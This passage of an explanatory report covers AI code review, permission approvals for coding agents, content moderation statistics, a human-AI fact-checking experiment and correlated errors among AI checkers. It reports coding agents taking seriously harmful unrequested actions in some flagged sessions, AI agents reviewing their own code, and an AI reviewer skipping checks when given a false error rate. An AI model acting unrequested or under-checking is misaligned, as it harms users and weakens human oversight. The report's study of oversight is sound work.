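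*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects that began using AI reviewers. Reviews became faster in two of the three groups of projects. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that switched rapidly to AI agents. Reviews did not speed up significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

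The study found no matching improvement in quality, which it measured as the absence of six warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing explanations. At least one sign was present in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. Any project that sends everything to one AI reviewer will show this sign, however good the reviews are. The study is therefore evidence about speed, but only weak evidence about how many errors get past review.

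Survey evidence is more alarming but weaker. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. When AI writes much of an organisation's code, at least one such outage is likely even if the code is no worse than a person's. Comparing outages per change for AI-written and human-written code of similar difficulty would be more useful.

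None of these studies compares how many defects reach production from similar AI-written changes with and without human review. A large firm could make this comparison by randomly choosing which low-risk changes skip human review, then tracing every later defect back to the change that caused it.

### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also run commands, which can delete files or send data elsewhere. Many agents ask the user for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic cites this as a reason to replace most requests with an automatic check.

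Reviewers can approve nearly every command and still be careful, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of similar requests. A person who read every request carefully might approve nearly as many.

Anthropic's experiment with planted errors is more informative. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

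However, the testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. By the basic rule, they had almost no reason to check. They also saw only one planted command each, whereas airport screeners see planted threats regularly and get immediate feedback. The screeners described earlier caught 88% of these threats. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the experiment probably understates how well people could check with better incentives and practice.

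Real users also deliberately choose to check less. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Paying more attention to each request would not change these choices.

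Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more. Counting only approvals would miss the checking that leads to these interruptions.

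There is some evidence of harm that got past users. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because these sessions had been flagged, the rate in ordinary use must be much lower, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

### Who has to sign off

Firms responded to the growing volume of AI-written code in opposite ways in 2026. After a series of outages at Amazon's online shop, the Financial Times obtained an internal email and a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to code changes made with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve all such changes.

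Amazon disputed this account, telling Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require senior approval. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information. The outages are therefore poor evidence about code review, and it is unclear whether the rule ever existed in the form described.

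Following a rule like this properly would take a lot of time. Suppose a senior engineer has to approve the work of five juniors, who each submit ten changes a week, and each change takes 15 minutes to read. Reading them all takes 12.5 hours a week. If AI doubles the juniors' output, it takes 25 hours, and the senior engineer has a strong reason to start approving changes unread. Like the double-reading rule in breast screening, a sign-off rule can't guarantee that the reviewer pays attention.

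Other firms have reduced the number of human approvals. The company that He and colleagues studied let AI reviewers approve some changes, and Anthropic made automatic checks the default for most Claude Code users in August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code itself, and that nobody on the team has a complete mental picture of the program. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

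*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 14% said that their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, while 47% said that it relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones, which matters most when the person who submits a change is the only human who reads it.

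### Reliability, volume or shared responsibility

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were just as likely to look at changes labelled as AI-written as at other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They left about 9% more comments on the AI-labelled changes and took about 20% longer to finish reviewing them. These results count against the idea that people check less because AI code has become more reliable, since they would then review AI-written changes less often than others. Greater trust in the company's code as a whole could still have contributed to the decline in checking, because this comparison would not detect it.

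Users of coding agents seem to check more carefully where they expect to disagree. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. This fits the basic rule, because a plan is quick to read and a bad one can waste hours. The difference may also reflect taste, since users can reject a good plan because they prefer another.

The evidence that volume affects checking is stronger. When the load per reviewer doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Kuhle's model of scarce attention similarly predicts that readers will check a fixed number of papers, no matter how many are written.

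*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also suggests that high volume reduces review. It tracked open-source AI research projects, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. People who submitted very large numbers of changes had fewer than 30% of them reviewed. For everyone else's changes without detectable AI use, the review rate stayed near 80% from early 2024 onwards. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But the heaviest submitters may use AI that the researchers could not detect, so the effects of volume and AI are hard to separate completely.

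Data on defects could help distinguish these explanations. In Lijo's model, if only the AI improves, the escape rate stays level as long as people still check. If reviewers' time instead becomes scarcer, and so more valuable, the escape rate rises. The steady revert rate at He and colleagues' company looks more like the first case, but reverts are too crude a measure of escaped errors to settle the question.

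Shared responsibility has the least direct evidence. Graphite, which sells code review software, found that 8.4% of merged pull requests had several approvers, none of whom left a comment. Each approver may have relied on the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma, or the changes may have been simple. People may rely on an AI reviewer in the same way. In Zhong and colleagues' study, when an agent started the review, it often posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer could not reproduce the bug but wrote that "the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. To test whether sharing the work makes reviewers less careful, a firm could plant errors in some changes and tell only some reviewers that another person or an AI will also check them.

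## What does content moderation show about dividing work between people and AI?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. A large platform receives far more posts than people could read, so software decides most cases and human reviewers see a small selection. Both software and reviewers can remove a post that broke no rule or leave up one that did. These two errors harm different people, who are not equally likely to get the decision reviewed.

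### From automatic removal to appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how software and people share moderation work in the European Union. Some software limits how fast an account can post, which stops bots. Other software recognises copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI systems then estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, they may leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also handle posts that users report, and the software puts the most urgent cases first, such as possible terrorism or posts that are spreading quickly.

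Users can ask Meta for another review if it removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. If Meta stands by its decision, users in the EU can take the dispute to an independent body, whose ruling does not bind Meta.

AI can also shorten the reviewers' queue. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta uses language models to take posts out of the queue when the company is sure the posts break no rules.

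### What the published figures measure

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. The table shows how much this varied by type of violation. Its last two columns are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Items restored per 100 complaints |
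|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 18 | 16 |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 9 | 35 |

Spam makes up nearly half of the total, and without it the automated share falls to 66%. Some automated removals repeat a human decision, because software can delete every copy of a post once a reviewer has judged it.

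TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). A year earlier, TikTok (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals. Much of the increase probably comes from comments, which TikTok's reports now include. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions from an earlier half-year.

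These automated shares cover only removals. They exclude posts that a reviewer checked and left up, so they don't measure how much of the checking people do.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. A few marketplaces dominate the total, so that percentage is a poor measure of how much speech moderation is automated. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* notes that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

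Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) measures error more directly, estimating that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct worldwide in mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that these estimates come from samples of removed posts that people have labelled, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements.

The same mistakes look much rarer as a share of all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in one quarter of 2025. If a platform removes 1% of posts and 9% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.09% of all posts. Both percentages would be accurate, but users need the 9% figure to judge how far to trust a removal.

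A platform can also make fewer wrongful removals by removing less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, cites a Digitalt Ansvar study that found Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

For posts left up, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from about 0.1% in late 2025 to between 0.07% and 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to language models. But prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid, and it depends on who labels the samples. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise by about half in late 2025 after Meta changed how it trained its reviewers.

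Figures on reversals differ even more. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users contested with them over two years. Meta later reversed only 4.1% of its automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram, but most of those decisions were never contested. For ordinary Facebook posts, Meta's rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that few people complain. Meta also warns that some of the posts it restored had not been removed by mistake, and that some mistakes remain uncorrected.

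### Appeals as checks paid for by the person harmed

An appeal is a check that the user starts and does some of the work for. It is worth making if the chance of success times the user's gain is greater than the effort of appealing. People whose posts are removed have a good reason to appeal, because they know the post and what they meant by it, and they bear much of the loss.

When a platform leaves a harmful post up, someone has to report it and then complain if the platform does nothing. This is another case of the volunteer's dilemma, because the effort mostly benefits other people. Victims of a scam may not recognise it until they have lost their money, and perhaps nobody in a group of sympathisers will object to a hateful post.

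Complaints help reviewers find mistakes. If 9% of removals are wrong, a reviewer who picks removed posts at random will find about one mistake in every 11 posts. On Facebook in the EU, Meta restored one item for every three complaints. But many mistakes never lead to a successful complaint. At an error rate of 9%, the 23.8 million removals would include about 2.1 million mistakes, and Meta restored only 786,000 items. The comparison is rough because the error rate is a worldwide figure from a year later.

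Facebook users complained 1.94 million times about posts left up and 2.25 million times about removals. Only 10% of the complaints about posts left up led to a removal, while 35% of the complaints about removals led to a restoration. Many people may report posts that they dislike but that break no rule. Meta may also miss real violations again on the second look.

The results are very different when organisations make the complaints. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes handled by this independent body about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Where the body could see the content, it disagreed with 52% of the removals and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up, including 70% of the decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech.

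| Where people complained | Removals reversed | Posts wrongly left up |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's own system, six months | 786,034 | 190,252 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, one year | About 300 | 1,350 |

Wrongful removals outnumber posts wrongly left up by four to one in Facebook's system, while at the Appeals Centre the ratio is reversed. Nearly half of the cases the Appeals Centre reviewed about posts left up came from three civil society organisations, which collect such cases to press for changes in moderation. Neither set of complaints is a random sample, so neither ratio shows which error is more common.

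Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts and wrongly leaves up 100 harmful ones. If complaints uncover 40% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the harmful posts left up, the platform will hear about 45 errors, 40 of them wrongful removals. It might respond by removing fewer posts, so that wrongful removals fall to 50 but harmful posts left up rise to 200. Complaints would then uncover only 30 errors, even though the total had risen from 200 to 250.

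Platforms also affect how hard it is to complain and what a successful complaint achieves. The European Commission has preliminarily found that the ways Meta lets users report illegal content and challenge decisions do not comply with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but could properly decide fewer than 150, because platforms rarely supplied the content it needed. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

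### Which cases should go to people?

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, updated in August 2026, directly tests whether dividing the work differently produces better decisions, which figures from platforms cannot show. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

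The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the 2024 experiment. It estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. For example, about 80% of the statements with an adjusted probability of 80% were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. But when the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

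Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives a probability *x*. The AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The most accurate policy gives each statement to the AI if that probability is larger than *V*(*x*), and to a person otherwise. The shape of *V* also shows how precisely to tell people the AI's probability. In this experiment *V* curved upwards at both ends, so people did better on average with the exact probability than with a vaguer one.

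The researchers used the first stage to predict the results of five policies, then tested the policies on 2,000 other people. Each person judged eight statements under each policy. In the table, statements that the AI decided alone count as taking no human time.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
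| AI when confident, otherwise people | Only the share of these uncertain statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | A low, middle or high probability | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy was to automate the statements where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's probability. Hiding that probability made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Seeing the AI's prediction mattered more when people decided every statement, raising accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

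The best policy produced 16 more correct answers per 1,000 statements than the AI alone and took 5.6 hours of human time, or 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. Having people decide everything with the AI's help took more than 12 hours and produced ten fewer correct answers than the AI alone.

### Why people did worse than the AI

People tried less hard when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. Across all statements, though, seeing the AI's prediction cut the time by only 8% and barely changed the quality of people's own evidence. The main exception was statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, where the chance that people's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

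Overconfidence did more damage. Among statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true, and among those they called definitely true, 16% were false. To see how people combined the two sources, the researchers estimated the strength of people's own evidence from the policy without AI predictions. They then fitted a rule based on log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false:

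log odds of the answer = 0.8 × log odds from the AI + 1.6 × log odds from own evidence

If the AI's estimate and the person's own evidence were independent, and true and false statements equally common, both weights should be 1. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, and the person's own evidence suggests 70%. With weights of 1, the combined probability is 37%, so the person should answer "false", but with the weights people actually used, it is 56%, and the person answers "true".

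The researchers estimate that people's accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if they had given their own evidence the right weight, but by only 0.1 if they had given the AI the right weight. By contrast, the radiologists described earlier gave the AI too little weight (0.26, compared with 0.87 for their own judgement). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves, but they did not test this explanation.

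### The same task with a better AI

Because *V* describes people, the researchers could estimate what would happen with a better AI without rerunning the experiment. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, access to web search and had it rate 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
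| Accuracy of the best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Sol still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but the researchers estimate the gain over full automation at only 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. On most of these statements, people do only slightly better than Sol would. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol just as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

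A negligible gain in accuracy can still be worth having if it takes little work. At 45 seconds per statement, each extra correct answer takes about 15 minutes of human time with GPT-4o and about 26 minutes with Sol. The basic rule for checking applies here too. Sending a statement to a person pays when

(*V*(*x*) − the AI's accuracy at *x*) × *L* > *k*

If a wrong answer wastes half an hour, a 45-second review is worthwhile only for statements where people are more accurate than the AI by over 2.5 percentage points. People would then review fewer than one statement in seven.

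Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Such answers may also make people look less accurate than they are.

### When less human checking is right

These results challenge the worry that human scrutiny will collapse. As the AI improves from GPT-4o to Sol, the share of statements that people should judge falls by more than two thirds. Requiring a person to decide every case would lower accuracy with Sol by 3.4 percentage points and take a great deal of time. An organisation would be sensible to cut back its human reviewers in these circumstances.

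Platforms have reduced their human moderation. Shopifreaks reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in its March report to about 5,900 in its next one, according to Social Media Today (2026).

Some of the human review that platforms cut may have had little value. If 97.6% of automated removals are correct, and a human review takes 30 seconds and catches every mistake, reviewers would spend about 21 minutes for each wrongful removal they found. That seems too long for most deleted comments, but well worth it when a small business has lost its main way of reaching customers. The staffing figures don't show which kind of review the platforms cut.

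### Disputed answers and confident errors

The experiment used politically neutral statements that people could check by looking them up. Moderators often have to judge questions that informed people disagree on, such as whether a joke is hateful. The Appeals Centre judges posts by the platforms' own policies, yet it disagreed with most of the decisions it reviewed. An AI that learns from reviewers' decisions can be 95% confident that a reviewer would allow a post, but the reviewer could still be wrong.

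Human review of disputed cases may also have benefits that don't show up in measures of accuracy. A moderator who keeps seeing the same hard case may realise that the rule needs changing, and users may accept an unwelcome decision more readily from a person. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer people to make the final decision in fact-checking, even where automation would be more accurate.

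Sending only uncertain cases to people also means that nobody checks the errors the AI makes with confidence. Under the best policy with Sol, 13.3% of answers would still be wrong. If people judge about two thirds of the statements they receive correctly, roughly two thirds of the remaining errors would be in statements that Sol decided alone. Sending all of those statements to people would increase the number of errors, because people are on average less accurate on them than Sol.

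The problem is more serious when the AI is confident but wrong. Scammers can keep rewording a post until the software passes it, and an AI may be worse at recognizing hateful slang in a small language. The Slovak group digiQ brought the Appeals Centre cases of hate speech that had mostly escaped automated filters or that platforms had not assessed at all. The Appeals Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review.

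Appeals correct some confident AI errors but not others. If the AI wrongly removes a post, its author can appeal. If the AI wrongly rates a post as harmless with high confidence, the post may never reach a human reviewer, and complaints about it seldom succeed. A platform that relies on AI confidence and appeals will therefore tend to miss harmful posts that its software rates as safe.

Random checks of what the AI has passed can measure this problem. Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers. If one view in 1,000 goes to a harmful post, a random sample of 10,000 views would include about ten such views, which is usually enough to notice if the rate doubles. At 30 seconds a view, the sample would take 83 hours to review. Repeating it in all 24 official EU languages would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

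## Can AI do the checking instead?

An AI model can compare a draft with its sources far faster and more cheaply than a person can. In most of the models described so far, fewer errors get through when checking takes less time or money. A worker who checks for the best length of time lets half as many errors through if finding them takes half as long. In the inspection game, replacing a $5 check with a 5-cent one lowers the supplier's error rate from 1% to 0.01%. A reader who would never spend half an hour checking an answer might run a check that takes a few seconds.

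These results hold only if the software finds errors as reliably as the check it replaces. A supplier who knows which errors the software misses can stop taking care to avoid them.

### What is left for people to find

Suppose an AI checker corrects errors in drafts before the analyst sees them. As before, 2% of drafts start with an error, the analyst's half-hour check finds 80% of the errors that remain, and each uncaught error wastes 50 hours. The AI check costs almost nothing. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts.

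| Errors the AI checker catches | Errors left for the analyst | Does the analyst still check? | Escaped errors | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Yes | 4 | 700 |
| 30% | 14 | Yes | 2.8 | 640 |
| 50% | 10 | No | 10 | 500 |
| 80% | 4 | No | 4 | 200 |
| 90% | 2 | No | 2 | 100 |

If the AI checker catches between 37.5% and 80% of errors, the analyst stops checking and more errors escape than with no AI checker. The total cost still falls, so an analyst who bears all of it is right to stop. The people who use the briefs may disagree if they bear most of the loss from errors.

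In Lijo's model of the best checking time, if an AI removes 90% of the errors from drafts with a 10% error rate before the analyst checks them, the analyst's checking falls from 12 minutes to less than one, but just as many errors escape. An AI can instead help the analyst find errors, for example by linking each figure to the right line of the filing. In the model, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the number that escape.

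A firm that hires a person as the last checker also faces the contracting paradox. Once an AI checker has removed 90% of the errors, the bonus for correct outputs has to be ten times as large to keep the person checking. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect).

### When checkers miss the same errors

The table assumes that the analyst is as good at finding the errors the AI missed as at finding others. If the analyst catches only 40% of the missed errors, the stopping rate doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%, and the analyst has even less reason to check.

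Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 6% if the second misses 60% of the errors the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

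*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 6% therefore means a correlation of about 0.56.

Adding more checkers doesn't help with errors that none of them can detect. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a tenth of those errors can't be detected by any available checker. About two in every 1,000 accepted outputs will still be wrong, however many checks they pass.

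The checker can also share errors with the model that wrote the output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites research by Tsui on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different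 companies and had different designs.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so a checker would miss a smaller share of all errors. Suppose an AI checker approves an answer when it matches its own, and is itself wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong. If the two models give the same answer on 60% of that half, the checker approves 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If the checker chose among the wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%.

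More accurate models can share a larger proportion of their errors and still be better checkers. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.26 between their misses, together miss 3.3%. If each misses only 2%, they together miss 1.2% even with a correlation of 0.6.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps, using 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as from their text. With one method of reading the activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Improving a checker's accuracy matters more than lowering the correlation. In the example with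 two checkers that each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving one checker's misses instead cuts them to 2.9%.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. A firm could use this test to find bad pairs of checkers, but a pair that passes may still share errors.

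Larger panels of AI judges add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation *ρ* are worth

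*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent votes, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the judges had erred independently. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed, explained less than a seventh of the shortfall.

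Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which claims Claude, Gemini and GPT have each confirmed. If Kohli's correlation applied to these models, three confirmations would be worth about 1.7 independent ones.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. No system that picks one of these models' answers can solve any of those 17. But 17 is a small number, and some of the failures could be mistakes in the answer key, as with many of Sol's apparent errors in fact-checking.

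Other evidence suggests that leading models differ more. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of long research and coding tasks. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% in research and 21% in coding. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors either model made, two checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes would together miss about 3%, close to what Gorbett and colleagues' correlation for different model families implies. A second AI check would then be useful, but the two checks would let through about three times as many mistakes as two independent checks.

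### Is a different model better than a second look?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at this task rather than from using a different model, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by each model. A weaker model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Reviewing in a new session was also not significantly better than reviewing in the session that produced the work, which is less encouraging than Tsui's result.

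The records of the original model's reviews are incomplete, and Song excluded one set because its origin was uncertain. The experiment still suggests that a draft may contain many mistakes after two AI reviews, since even the mixed pair missed more than two fifths of the planted errors.

### AI reviewers of code

Software teams already use AI reviewers on a large scale. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* counted 5,518 adopted suggestions from AI reviewers and 3,467 from people. A suggestion counted as adopted if the code's author later changed the same line, so these counts show that authors often act on AI comments, but not that the comments prevented defects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research finding that AI reviews of agents' code focus on style more than on deeper problems.

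*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests involving coding agents. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the lower merge rate for AI-only reviews partly to comments that give a pull request's author little to act on. Another possibility is that projects leave the changes they care least about to the AI and then forget them.

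An AI reviewer may also lack the information it needs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification, meaning a statement of what the program should do, can only compare the code with itself. If a program charges sales tax on exempt goods throughout, the code is consistent, and the reviewer has nothing to show that the tax is a mistake.

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checks can produce false confidence. In their model, firms use AI verification wherever it is cheaper than human verification, so the share of work counted as verified stays high. But the work may be getting worse if the AI checker and the AI worker fail in the same ways.

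Suppose people check half of a firm's outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them. The firm then switches to an AI that checks everything but catches only 30% of errors. The share of outputs checked rises from 50% to 100%, but the share of errors caught falls from 40% to 30%. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviews came to cover most changes, but this doesn't show how many errors the reviews caught.

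### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested how an AI decides how much to check. One Claude model drafted briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs. The figures came from filings newer than the models' training data. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period.

The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine look-ups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each look-up as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. Checking everything therefore counted as 27 minutes and was better than checking nothing when the error rate was above 4.5%.

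When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer made either no look-ups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. It checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% or more.

A short check would sometimes have been better. In a separate test, a single look-up caught 32% of planted errors because the reviewer was good at choosing where to look. At an error rate of 2%, one look-up would take three minutes and save an expected 3.8 minutes.

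Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When Lijo told it the true rate for the same drafts, it let no errors through. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of expected loss.

The reviewer missed errors only when it didn't look up a line that would have revealed them. In all 20 cases where it did, it corrected the figure. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

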